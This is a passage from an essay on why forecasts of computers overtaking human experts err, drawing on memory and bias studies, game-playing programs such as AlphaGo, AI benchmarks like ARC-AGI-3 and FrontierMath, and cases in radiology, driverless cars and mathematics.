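People may also underestimate how much anyone will learn. Nate Kornell and Robert Bjork reported 12 experiments on this in *A Stability Bias in Human Memory* (2009). Participants learned a list of word pairs and predicted how many they would remember after studying it between one and four times. They predicted little or no gain from the extra study, but their scores rose a lot. When the researchers asked directly, the same people agreed that studying helps.

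In *Underpredicting Learning after Initial Experience with a Product* (2011), Darron Billeter, Ajay Kalra and George Loewenstein studied people learning unfamiliar skills, such as typing on a rearranged keyboard. After a first try, the participants underestimated how quickly they would improve.

In the best-known study of this kind, *The End of History Illusion* (2013), Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson surveyed more than 19,000 people about their personalities, values and tastes. At every age, people reported having changed more in the previous ten years than they expected to change in the next ten.

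The comparison is open to criticism, because people can expect to change without knowing in which direction. If your score on a trait is equally likely to rise or fall by one point, your best guess is that it will stay the same, even though you are certain to change. People may also exaggerate how different they used to be. These objections matter less for skill, because practice usually changes it in one direction, but the study didn't measure skill.

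In all these studies people predicted changes in themselves, whereas a crossover forecast is usually about somebody else. The learning experiments also involved beginners and short periods of practice. If experts underrated their own future learning in the same way, we would expect their forecasts of when computers would beat them to be too early. Players' recorded forecasts were more often too late, so something else must have outweighed any such tendency.

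Underrating learning in general doesn't make a forecast too early in any case. Take a program that is 300 rating points behind, gains 60 a year and faces experts who gain 30. It will draw level in ten years. A forecaster who halves both rates will expect it to take 20:

300/(30 − 15) = 20

If the forecaster instead underestimates both rates by 20 points a year, the answer is still ten years. The forecast is too early only if the forecaster underestimates the experts' rate by more than the program's.

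The best chess players gained only about two rating points a year, while programs gained 30. Underestimating the programs' gain by just three points would have more than cancelled the error of ignoring human progress. Exponential growth bias, the tendency to underestimate growth that compounds, could easily have caused a larger underestimate.

### Announced and unannounced progress

People hear about much of a program's progress because developers release numbered versions, testers publish ratings and companies issue press releases. Nobody announces it when grandmasters get better at defending a certain kind of position, and their ratings won't rise if they all improve together.

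This could affect forecasts through the availability heuristic, which means judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested it in *Availability* (1973) by having people listen to lists of 39 names. Each list had 19 famous people of one sex and 20 less famous people of the other. Of the 99 people who judged whether a list had more men or women, 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names. News about programs may likewise make their progress easier to remember than that of human players, though the experiment didn't involve rates of improvement.

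In a more relevant study, *How to overcome algorithm aversion*, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) told 400 people about either a psychologist or an algorithm that assessed personality traits. Some read only that 80% of the assessments had been correct. Others read that accuracy had risen from 60% in the first three months to 70% over six months and 80% over the year. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how well the psychologist or algorithm could learn from mistakes.

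| | Overall result only | Improving record |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithm | 4.48 | 5.87 |
| Psychologist | 5.76 | 6.08 |

Seeing a record of improvement raised participants' ratings of the algorithm by 1.39 points and of the psychologist by only 0.32. Most participants apparently assumed that a person could learn but needed evidence to believe that an algorithm could. Publicity about progress may therefore change people's expectations of machines much more than those of human experts.

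People watching a game often see the program's record improve but see nothing comparable for the players. The closest comparison to this in the table is 5.87 for the algorithm and 5.76 for the psychologist, a difference that could be due to chance. So seeing the machine's progress seems to have raised people's view of its ability to learn to the level of the human's, but not above it.

Public failures can lower people's opinion of machines. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose between the forecasts of a statistical model and those of a person. Seeing the model's results reduced participants' confidence in it in all four studies that tested this, while seeing the person's results reduced confidence in the person in only one, even though the person made larger errors. Spectators may likewise lower their opinion of a program that loses a public game more than they would for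 a human player.

### What people believe about machines

Dietvorst and colleagues also asked participants whether the model or the human forecaster was better at "getting better with practice". In each of four studies, the average answer was between 3.6 and 3.9 on a scale from 1 (the model was much better) to 5 (the human was much better). Reich and colleagues found the same belief among 200 people who thought about predicting personality traits or recommending treatment for a disease. The participants rated humans' ability to learn such a task at 5.5 to 5.8 on a scale from 1 to 7, and algorithms' at 4.6 to 4.7.

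If people thought the same way about games, they would expect experts to improve faster than programs and predict too late a date for programs to overtake them. But the questions were about whether an algorithm learns, and the model in the earlier studies was a fixed formula. Deep Blue got stronger between its two matches with Kasparov because engineers improved it. Someone could believe that a program learns nothing from its losses and still expect next year's version to be much stronger.

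These beliefs may be changing now that many programs do learn from data. Chicago Booth's *What Are Human Rights in an A.I. World?* reports Dietvorst's suggestion, which he hadn't tested, that people may become more likely to expect near-perfect forecasts from such programs. Fossett (2026) has registered a trial, *Anticipating AI*, on beliefs about technological progress and decisions about learning, but the public entry omits the abstract so that participants won't see it.

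People can also expect too much of a machine from the start. In one study by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants estimated how well a model and a person would rank the 50 US states by airline traffic. Those who had seen no results expected the model to place about 30 states exactly right and the person about 17. The true figures were 6 and 2. Participants overestimated both, and they also overestimated the model's lead, expecting about 14 states instead of 4.

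*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) reports similar expectations in a question-answering task where each participant had a teammate, either another person or an AI program. Participants expected the AI to do better on average than other humans, and its performance to vary less from one type of problem to another.

People may also wrongly assume that a machine's abilities go together as a person's do. *Human Learning about AI Performance* (2024) calls this "performance anthropomorphism". By this account, people who see an AI do well at one task conclude that it has high general ability, so they expect it to do well at others. For example, a chess player who finds brilliant combinations usually also knows what to do in a blocked position, but the programs of around 2000 often played such positions badly. A spectator impressed by the programs' tactics could have thought they were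 closer to overtaking grandmasters than they were.

Either of these mistakes could make a forecast too early, even if the forecaster allowed correctly for human progress, because the estimate of the gap would be wrong.

### Explanations that need no bias

Forecasts can also be too early because the people making them benefit from an early date. It can help researchers attract funding, programmers or publicity, and being wrong seldom hurts them much. McCarthy and Michie may have made their chess bet with Levy partly to encourage programmers. The inventor of a game that is supposed to be hard for computers, on the other hand, has a reason to say that people will stay ahead for years.

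Even honest forecasts can give a misleading impression if we hear mainly from optimists. Suppose ten programmers estimate how long it will take to beat the best players at a game. The right answer is ten years, and their estimates are correct on average, with a standard deviation of four years. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the lowest of the ten estimates will typically be about

10 − 1.54 × 4 ≈ 3.8 years

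Programmers who made that estimate were the most likely to start work on the game and talk about it in public. Those who expected a longer struggle had less reason to start, and we don't know their forecasts.

Developers can choose which results to show. If a program wins 30% of its games against an expert, it has an 83% chance of winning at least one game out of five. If the developers announce only the win, the program will look much stronger than it is. Developers can also wait to arrange a public match until they expect to win, which leads earlier forecasts to underestimate the program. DeepMind kept AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui secret for about three months, so outsiders were forecasting without the most important evidence during that time.

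A program's first results may also include a novelty advantage, because human players have not yet adapted to it. Suppose this advantage is worth 100 rating points, and the true gap is 300 points and closing by 30 a year. The program will draw level in ten years, but the gap looks like only 200 points in the early results, so a forecaster would predict six years and eight months. That prediction follows correctly from the results, although someone who knew what had happened in other games would expect the players to adapt.

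All these explanations could be true at once. We can't tell from past forecasts how much each contributed, because we usually know the date a forecaster gave but not how fast they thought machines and human experts were improving.

### An experiment that would test the explanation

An experiment could measure how often people ignore the leaders' progress by using an invented game in which researchers set both sides' progress in advance. One side is 300 points behind and gains 60 points a year, while the leaders gain 30. Participants study the past five years of results and predict when the trailing side will catch up. The correct answer is ten years, but anyone who ignores the leaders' progress will answer five. Paying participants for accuracy would remove any reason to give an early date for publicity.

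The researchers would tell one third of the participants that a program was catching up with human experts, another third that human experts were catching up with a program, and the rest that younger players were catching up with older ones. The numbers would be identical in all three cases. Half of each group would see both sides' progress on a fixed scale, while the other half would see the trailing side's progress but only the leaders' current strength. The researchers would also vary the wording of the question, asking some participants when the trailing side would catch up and others how long the leaders would stay ahead.

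If people notice machines' progress more, those who see both records should give the earliest dates when a program is catching up and the latest when a program is leading. If focalism is the cause, forecasts should depend on the wording and not on which side is the machine. If the cause is that human progress is hard to see, forecasts should become accurate once people see both records, though that result would also fit the explanations based on incentives and misleading early results.

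After giving a date, participants would estimate how much each side gains per year. Someone who correctly puts the leaders' gain at 30 points but still answers "five years" has noticed the leaders' progress but failed to account for it. The trivia players made the same mistake with their opponents' knowledge.

The three stories, two kinds of record and two wordings make twelve groups. Forecasts of this sort vary widely. If about two thirds of them fall between half and twice the typical answer, an experiment with about 160 people in each group, or 1,920 in all, would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting a 25% difference between any two groups.

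An invented game leaves out press coverage, loyalty to one side and years of experience with real players. Researchers could include these influences by surveying programmers, players and spectators just before a new program's first public match. Each person would predict how well the program and the best human players would do two years later against the same fixed opponent, such as an old version of the program that nobody had been able to study. The researchers could then check separately whether people had underestimated the players' progress and whether they had overestimated the program's.

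## Why do tasks called computer-resistant fall?

People who called a task computer-resistant usually meant that it was hard given the programming methods of the time and the effort going into it. Both can change within a few years, and as they changed, computers overtook human experts at many tasks that had seemed safe. But some tasks have kept the label for decades, a few of them mainly because hardly anyone has tried to write a strong program.

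### How far ahead can a program look?

The usual argument that a game resists computers starts from its branching factor, the average number of legal moves on a turn. If a program has b moves to choose from on each turn and looks d turns ahead, it has to examine about

b^d positions

counting each player's move as one turn. In chess, b is about 35, so looking 16 turns ahead (eight for each player) means examining about 5 × 10^24 positions. In Arimaa b is about 17,000, and the same amount of work lets a program look only

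16 × log 35/log 17,000 ≈ 5.8

turns ahead, or about three for each player.

No real program examines that many positions. Chess programs use alpha-beta search, which drops a move as soon as it finds one reply that refutes it. If the program always tried the best move first, it would examine only about b^(d/2) positions, or about 2 × 10^12 for 16 turns of chess. The same formula applies to Arimaa, so the comparison of 16 turns with about 6 still holds. In practice, Arimaa programs gained less than chess programs. Captures are good moves to try first, but only about 3% of steps in Arimaa are captures, compared with about 19% of moves in chess.

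Faster hardware also helps less in Arimaa than in chess. Without alpha-beta search, a chess program needs a computer 35 times as fast to look one turn further ahead, and an Arimaa program needs one 17,000 times as fast. If computers double in speed every two years, gaining that extra turn takes about 10 years in chess and 28 in Arimaa. Alpha-beta search with perfect move ordering would halve both times.

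These figures overstate how hard Arimaa is for programs, because a turn of up to four steps accomplishes more than a single chess move. They also depend on what counts as a different move. *Move Ranking and Evaluation in the Game of Arimaa* (Wu, 2011) reports an average of 16,064 possible moves per turn across 14,115 games. An earlier thesis by Christ-Jan Cox gave 276,386, because Cox counted the same steps in a different order as a different move. Measured by the number of possible positions, another common measure, Arimaa is slightly simpler than chess, with about 10^43 against 10^47.

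A more basic objection is that people face the same 17,000 moves. A high branching factor makes a game harder for both people and computers, and it favors people only if they can ignore bad moves in a way that programs can't. Arimaa players had that advantage for years, until Wu taught his program Sharp to find the likely good moves.

Other games also show that the branching factor is a poor guide to how hard a game is for computers. Backgammon's is about 400 with the dice included, compared with about 250 for Go. Yet in the 1990s Gerald Tesauro's program TD-Gammon played nearly as well as the best people while looking only two or three turns ahead, because it had learned to judge positions well. In bridge, a player never has more than 13 cards to choose from, but programs have struggled because the other players' cards are hidden.

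### How programs became strong at Go

A program that can't search to the end of the game has to judge the positions where it stops. Counting the pieces is a good start in chess, but in Go a stone's value depends on whether its group will survive, which may not become clear for another fifty moves. Until about 2006, programmers tried to solve this by writing down what strong players knew. Their programs matched patterns of stones, picked a few plausible moves and searched small areas of the board.

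Rémi Coulom's Monte Carlo tree search replaced the handwritten judgement with the results of thousands of partly random games. The program plays more of these games from the moves that have done best so far. A common rule, which Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published in 2006, is to try next whichever move has the highest value of

win rate + c × √(ln N/n)

where N is the number of random games played from the position so far, n is the number that began with this move, and c sets how much the program explores. Suppose c is 0.5 and the program has played 1,000 games. One move has won 55% of 800 games and another 48% of 50. Their values are about 0.60 and 0.67, so the program tries the second move again, because it has less evidence about it.

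DeepMind measured the gain from random games when it compared AlphaGo with older programs. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives GNU Go, which used the older approach, a rating of 431. Fuego and Pachi, two free programs that used random games, were rated 1148 and 1298, and Coulom's own program, Crazy Stone, was rated 1929. Not all of the difference came from the random games, since Coulom had spent years on other improvements.

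AlphaGo added two neural networks. One learned from 30 million positions in games between people to predict the move a strong player would make, and got it right 57% of the time, compared with 44% for the best earlier method. This narrowed the search, much as Wu's model did in Arimaa. The other network estimated each side's chance of winning, so it provided the evaluation that nobody had managed to write by hand. It learned from 30 million positions that AlphaGo had produced by playing against itself. DeepMind also tested versions with one or both networks removed:

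| Version of AlphaGo | Rating |
|---|---|
| Random games, neither network | 1457 |
| Random games and the winning-chance network | 2077 |
| Random games and the move-prediction network | 2416 |
| Random games and both networks | 2890 |

The two networks together added 1,433 points to the rating. The random games still mattered, because a version with both networks but no random games was rated only 2,177.

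AlphaGo Zero, published in October 2017, did not learn from human games or use random games to evaluate positions. It started by playing random moves against itself, using a single network that both suggested moves and estimated the chance of winning. A search using the network chose better moves than the network alone, so DeepMind trained the network to imitate the search and predict the winner. The improved network then played the next round of games. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero won 100 games to 0 against the version that had defeated Lee Sedol.

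A larger AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, reached a rating of 5185, compared with 3739 for the version that beat Lee. Some of that gain came from the new network design rather than from learning without human games. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues (2017) found in *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* that the design added roughly 1,200 points.

The mathematician I. J. Good anticipated the solution in 1965. He thought Go would be harder to program than chess because its principles were "more qualitative and mysterious". He expected that programmers would have to either formalise those principles or design a program that learns. For the next forty years, most Go programmers tried to formalise the principles.

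### Tests built to be hard for machines

Researchers have also designed tests of abilities they thought computers lacked. One of the best known is the Winograd Schema Challenge, which Hector Levesque, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern described in 2012 as an alternative to the Turing test. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", "it" means the trophy. If "big" becomes "small", "it" means the suitcase. The designers chose sentences in which the meaning of "it" is obvious to people but a program couldn't easily work it out from statistics about text.

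The best program in a 2016 Winograd Schema Challenge contest got 58% right. By 2019 several language models had passed 90%, after training on huge amounts of text and then on sentences similar to those in the test. They used a much more powerful version of the method the test was meant to defeat. Davis and Morgenstern co-wrote a 2022 paper, *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge*.

François Chollet's ARC-AGI tests measure how well a system learns something new. In the first version, published in 2019, each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other. Chollet later noted that general-purpose language models had taken four years to go from 0% to 5%. In December 2024, seven months after the model that scored 5% came out, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7%, although OpenAI had trained it on the public practice puzzles.

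The second version, ARC-AGI-2, came out in 2025. The best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, according to ARC Prize (2025), the foundation that runs the tests. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best entry in 2026 scored 91.25%.

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, consists of small turn-based games with no instructions. The player has to discover both the rules and the goal. People who had never seen the games solved all 135 of them, while every leading model scored below 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. The score for each level is

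(human's actions/model's actions)²

with a maximum of 1. The human figure comes from the second best of ten first-time players. A model that needs four times as many actions as this player scores 6%, one that needs twice as many scores 25%, and one that needs the same number scores 100%. So a model that starts at four times the human's number of actions can appear to go from failure to complete success by halving its own number twice.

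In July 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The commentator Alberto wrote in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that, if the trend on the chart continued, models would nearly solve the test by the end of the year. Later that month Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2%. In September GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the standard setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By December the highest score in the standard setup was 81.2%, by Claude Fable 5.2, so Alberto's extrapolation was slightly too early for that setup but right for the other.

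The setups differ in what a model can remember. In the standard one, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, its earlier reasoning carries over between moves, and software condenses the history when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports a large effect. Chollet accepts such settings if they are available to everyone and weren't made for the test, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. Forecasts about this test therefore need to state the setup, as forecasts about StarCraft need to state the speed limit.

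FrontierMath, from the research group Epoch AI, tests advanced mathematics with unpublished problems whose answers a computer can check. When it came out in November 2024, models solved fewer than 2% of the problems. The mathematician Terence Tao, who had seen some of the hardest, expected them to resist AI for at least several years. Epoch later added Tier 4, a harder set of 50 problems that can take experts weeks. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved 13% of those it attempted in 2025. By June 2026, Claude Fable 5 was solving 87% of the easier problems and 88% of a revised Tier 4, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 98% for that model. This was less than two years after FrontierMath came out, sooner than Tao had expected.

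In January 2025, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam, a set of about 2,500 difficult questions from many academic subjects. Its makers called it the last exam of its kind, but they didn't expect it to stay difficult for long. The leading models scored below 10% at first, and the makers thought a model could plausibly score above 50% by the end of the year. That forecast was about right. In July 2025, xAI reported that Grok 4 Heavy had scored slightly over 50% on the questions without images.

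Progress since then has been slower. Journal du Net's *Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2* gives November 2026 scores of 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 and 57.2% for GPT-6 Astra, with tools such as web search allowed. Some of the remaining difficulty may come from mistakes in the exam. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that about 29% of the official answers in chemistry and biology conflicted with published research. To get full marks on such questions, a model would have to repeat the mistakes.

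| Test | Published | Early score | Score in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd schemas | 2012 | 58% (2016) | Above 90% since 2019 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2019 | 5% for language models (2024) | 97.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | 24% (best contest entry, 2025) | 91.25% (best contest entry) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 2026 | Below 1% | 81.2% standard, 100% with reasoning kept |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | 2025 | 13% (2025) | 98% (revised version) |
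| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | Below 10% | 74.2% with tools |

A high score shows that a model can answer the questions on a test, which may be easier than mastering the ability the test was designed to measure. Companies can train models on similar questions once they know the format. Anthropic developed Opus 5 after the format of ARC-AGI-3 became public, and the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games, than on ARC-AGI-3. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 did well on a Witness puzzle with common rules, but worse than its predecessor on a game that combined rules in a less familiar way.

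### Can language models play games they haven't seen?

In 2026 the computer scientist Julian Togelius and colleagues argued that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it has not seen before. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* describes their reasons. Game-playing programs usually master one game through millions of attempts, and small changes to the game can make them useless. People bring years of experience with objects and goals to a new game, and designers build games around what people already understand. One learning program needed about four million key presses, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, whereas a person usually learns a new game in under ten hours.

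The early results on ARC-AGI-3 supported this. Models scored below 1% and mistook the new games for old ones. According to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, GPT-5.5 treated a game about combining keys as Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball off a paddle to destroy bricks.

By September the claim was no longer true of games like these. When Astra kept its earlier reasoning, it solved nearly all of the hidden games and used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. It also worked out the rules of each game and invented its own shorthand to track them. The people it outperformed were playing for the first time, so this doesn't show that it could beat someone who had practised.

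Togelius and colleagues also proposed a much harder test, which nobody has passed. A model would have to win each of the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on any of them, in about the time a person would need. Many of those games require fast reactions, last dozens of hours or have no single goal. ARC-AGI-3 has none of these difficulties. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports the organisers' warning that ARC-AGI-3's closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the open-ended complexity of the real world. So language models can now learn some unfamiliar games faster than most people, but we don't know whether they could do the same with a typical commercial game.

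### Why do people expect tasks to last too long?

Exponential growth bias may be part of the explanation. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), Willem Wagenaar and Sabato Sagaria asked people to extend exponentially rising series, shown as numbers or graphs. Often two thirds of the participants gave answers below 10% of the correct value. Explaining exponential growth beforehand didn't help. In a representative American sample, Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff (2016) found that about a third of people ignored compounding completely, even though they could earn money for accurate answers. Joris Lammers and colleagues (2020) found the same kind of error in people's estimates of the spread of the coronavirus.

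None of these studies asked about computers, and the bias doesn't apply directly to ratings. Computing power has grown exponentially, but chess programs' ratings rose by a roughly steady number of points a year, so a straight line was the right shape for forecasting them.

Wins are more misleading. Suppose a program starts 800 rating points behind the best player and gains 100 a year. Its expected score rises as follows:

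| Year | Points behind | Expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 800 | 1% |
| 1 | 700 | 2% |
| 2 | 600 | 3% |
| 3 | 500 | 5% |
| 5 | 300 | 15% |
| 7 | 100 | 36% |
| 8 | 0 | 50% |

After three years, someone who extends the scores in a straight line will expect the program to need another 31 years to catch up, but it will need only five. A program that is improving steadily can therefore easily seem to be making no progress. ARC-AGI-3's squared scores have a similar effect. Near the top of a test, however, a straight-line forecast can overestimate progress, because the last few questions may be unusually hard or have wrong answers in the answer key.

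Forecasters also go wrong by extending the trend of one method, as Bostrom and Coulom did with Go programs in 2014. Nobody could have known when DeepMind's breakthrough would come, but forecasters can allow for the possibility of one. Suppose the current method will take 20 years to catch up, and each year there is a 10% chance that a new method will close the gap at once. The chance that a new method appears within seven years is 1 − 0.9^7, or about 52%, so the program is more likely than not to catch up by then, even though the trend points to 20 years.

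That 10% figure matters a great deal and is hard to estimate. Someone who sets it too high will make the same kind of mistake as Simon and Newell, who expected much better chess programs within ten years. Trends can also slow down, as they did in chess after the early 1980s.

Some forecasters also predict too late a date because they believe that programmers can't automate a skill that experts can't explain. The philosopher Michael Polanyi observed in the 1960s that people know more than they can tell. Levy relied on this belief in his forecast about Go. The belief holds for programs that people write by hand, but not for programs that learn from examples, as AlphaGo did, or from a clear result, such as who won. It is still a reason for caution about tasks where good examples are rare and nobody can quickly tell whether the work was done well.

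People also tend to assume that the effort put into a task will stay the same. For its match against Fan Hui, AlphaGo ran on 1,202 processors and 176 graphics chips, far more than a hobbyist could afford. A task's reputation for being hard can attract this kind of investment. ARC Prize (2024) knew of at least seven well-funded startups that had changed their priorities to work on its test, ARC-AGI-1, and had heard from several large companies that had started their own projects. That year 1,430 teams entered the competition, and 8,466 entered the two competitions of 2026. A forecaster who measured progress on ARC-AGI-1 before the prize would have missed most of this effort.

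Calling a published test computer-resistant can help lead to computers passing it. This happens much less with a game that has few players and a small prize, such as Arimaa, which computers took twelve years to beat.

### Which tasks have kept the label?

Most of these examples are tasks that fell, so a list made before the outcomes were known is a better sample. In 2011 Wu named Go, bridge and many variants of poker as classic games in which computers still fell short of expert play, and described Arimaa as another game that resisted them. The best Arimaa programs were about 300 rating points behind the best players. Wu pointed out that nobody had yet seriously tried to apply machine learning to the game.

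| Game | When programs reached the top | Years after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Arimaa | 2015 or later | At least 4 |
| Go | 2017 | 6 |
| Poker (six-player no-limit hold 'em) | 2019 | 8 |
| Bridge | Not shown by late 2026 | More than 15 |

The three that fell lasted an average of about six years, if we date Arimaa's fall to 2015. Including bridge raises the average to more than eight, and that figure will keep rising while bridge remains unbeaten. In 2022 a program from the French company NukkAI did better than eight world champions at one part of bridge, playing the cards after the bidding has finished. The program didn't bid or defend, and no program is known to have beaten a top partnership at the whole game.

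The board game Octi, by contrast, is still called computer-resistant because few people have worked on programs for it since 2001. Soon after its release in 1999, researchers noted that the methods used in chess worked badly for it. In a 2001 tournament, a program beat the game's designer on a small board but not on the full-sized one. We can learn almost nothing from these early results about how hard Octi is for today's methods.

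Lists of unsolved tests can mislead in the opposite direction, because researchers replace each test once models have mastered it. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require new ideas. Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* describes a successor to FrontierMath, a set of 68 math problems that nobody had solved by August 2026. There will always be some test on which models do badly, even if they master each one within a few months.

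Computers have also not yet mastered tasks that resemble ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none did them to the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

Football may remain computer-resistant longest. In 1997 the founders of RoboCup, a yearly robot competition, set the goal of building a humanoid team that could beat the World Cup winners under the official rules by the middle of the century. Almost thirty years later, no robot team could compete with a professional side. The founders allowed more than fifty years, so their forecast may still prove right.

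## Does the pattern hold in professions and research?

The best-known forecasts about professions gave dates that were too early, mainly because the jobs included much more than the tasks computers had learned. In mathematics and AI research, most forecasts made since 2021 have given dates that were too late. Improvement among human experts explains little of either error.

### Radiology

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said programs would obviously do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten, and the ten years have just ended.

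Hospitals kept training radiologists. Deena Mousa reported in Works in Progress that American radiology programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in 2025, and that radiologists earned $520,000 on average, 48% more than in 2015. According to the New York Times, the Mayo Clinic had 55% more radiologists in 2025 than when Hinton made his prediction. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only reading images. He thought he had been wrong about the timing but right about the direction.

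For some kinds of image he was close to right even on timing. In a 2020 study by Google researchers, a program read a set of mammograms more accurately than all six radiologists it was compared with. A Swedish trial called MASAI then tested AI in ordinary breast screening of more than 100,000 women. In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every scan. In the AI group, a program scored each scan for risk, and only the riskiest went to two radiologists. Radiologists in that group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers. In results published in January 2026, slightly fewer women in the AI group developed cancer between screenings, 1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76. The trial established that the new method was at least as good as the old one, though a radiologist still read every scan.

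Programs were much further behind at reading all kinds of scan. In September 2025 researchers published Radiology's Last Exam, a test of 50 difficult cases. Specialists diagnosed 83% correctly, trainees 45% and GPT-5, then OpenAI's newest model, 30%. Two months later Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 51%, ahead of the trainees. Hinton's five-year date was therefore too early for reading scans in general. Models have improved so much in 2026 that the ten-year date is harder to judge.

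Even a perfect reader of images would not replace radiologists. A study at three Vancouver hospitals found that they spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. The rest went on such things as talking to other doctors, supervising scans and teaching. If a program took over all the reading, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100, as long as the amount of work stayed the same. But if doctors ordered 56% more scans, and the other tasks grew in proportion, hospitals would need all 100 again:

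1/0.64 ≈ 1.56

Something similar had happened earlier, when hospitals switched from film to digital images. Radiologists could read scans faster, and doctors ordered more of them.

Radiologists also adapted by using AI. It helped the readers in the Swedish trial find more cancers, so a program would have had to outperform radiologists who were using AI themselves. This helps explain why radiologists kept their jobs, but not why GPT-5 scored 30% on a test that radiologists took unaided.

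### Driverless cars

Several companies expected driverless cars by about 2020. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of the taxi company Lyft, wrote that most Lyft rides would be in autonomous cars within five years. Ford planned to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year.

Zimmer's forecast was at least five years too early. In 2021 the main public service without anyone at the wheel was Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, which covered part of the Phoenix area. By February 2026 Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas, about 2.5% of the roughly 16 million rides a week that Lyft gave in 2024.

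Human drivers hadn't improved enough to matter. The US road death rate was about 1.2 per 100 million miles driven in both 2016 and 2024. That rate also depends on cars, roads and medical care, but it gives no sign that human drivers were becoming harder for computers to match.

The companies were slowed by the variety of things that happen on roads and by how safe people already are. In a 2016 RAND report, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a single death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as people. With a human rate r of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, the distance is

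−ln(0.05)/r ≈ 275 million miles

A hundred cars would have to drive day and night at 25 miles an hour for twelve and a half years before anyone could know whether they were safe enough, so a prototype could look finished long before then.

Less severe crashes are more common, so evidence on them came sooner. Waymo's researchers compared 56.7 million driverless miles with human driving in the same cities and found 85% fewer crashes causing serious injury. The human drivers were typical ones, including some who were drunk or tired. In games, a computer has to beat the best players to count as overtaking people, and nobody has tested Waymo against the best drivers. The average matters more to passengers, and by that standard Waymo's cars had overtaken people by 2025 on the roads where they operated.

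A more recent forecast failed partly because Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, didn't specify where it applied. In March 2025 he predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had happened at Anthropic but not everywhere. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, still called the prediction clearly wrong. Programmers elsewhere could have used similar models, so slow adoption caused much of the delay.

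### Competition mathematics

In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to collect predictions about four AI tests. One was MATH, a set of 12,500 problems from school competitions, on which the best model at the time had scored 6.9%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022 and 52% by June 2025. On the last day of June 2022, Google announced that its model Minerva had scored 50.3%, close to what the forecasters had expected three years later.

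The researchers who made MATH had been more pessimistic. They calculated that if the trend continued, a model would need about 10^35 parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, to score 40%. Minerva had 5.4 × 10^11. Google trained it on scientific papers and web pages containing mathematics, had it write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers to each problem. The trend was based on larger versions of the old method, so it couldn't account for these changes.

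Hypermind's forecasters underestimated progress on a broad test of academic knowledge, where they expected a top score of 57.1% and the best model reached 67.5%. But they overestimated progress on a test of recognising images that someone had subtly altered to fool the program, where they expected 70.4% and the result was 66.6%.

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for superforecasters and specialists, some of them AI researchers. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the specialists gave it 8.6%. The superforecasters typically expected a gold medal in 2035, and the specialists in 2030.

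Two well-known writers on AI risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky and the AI researcher Paul Christiano, disagreed about how likely an AI was to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Yudkowsky put the chance at more than 16% and Christiano at less than 8%. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and scored 35 points out of 42, the minimum for gold that year. Few mathematicians had expected programs to become that good so quickly, according to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026).

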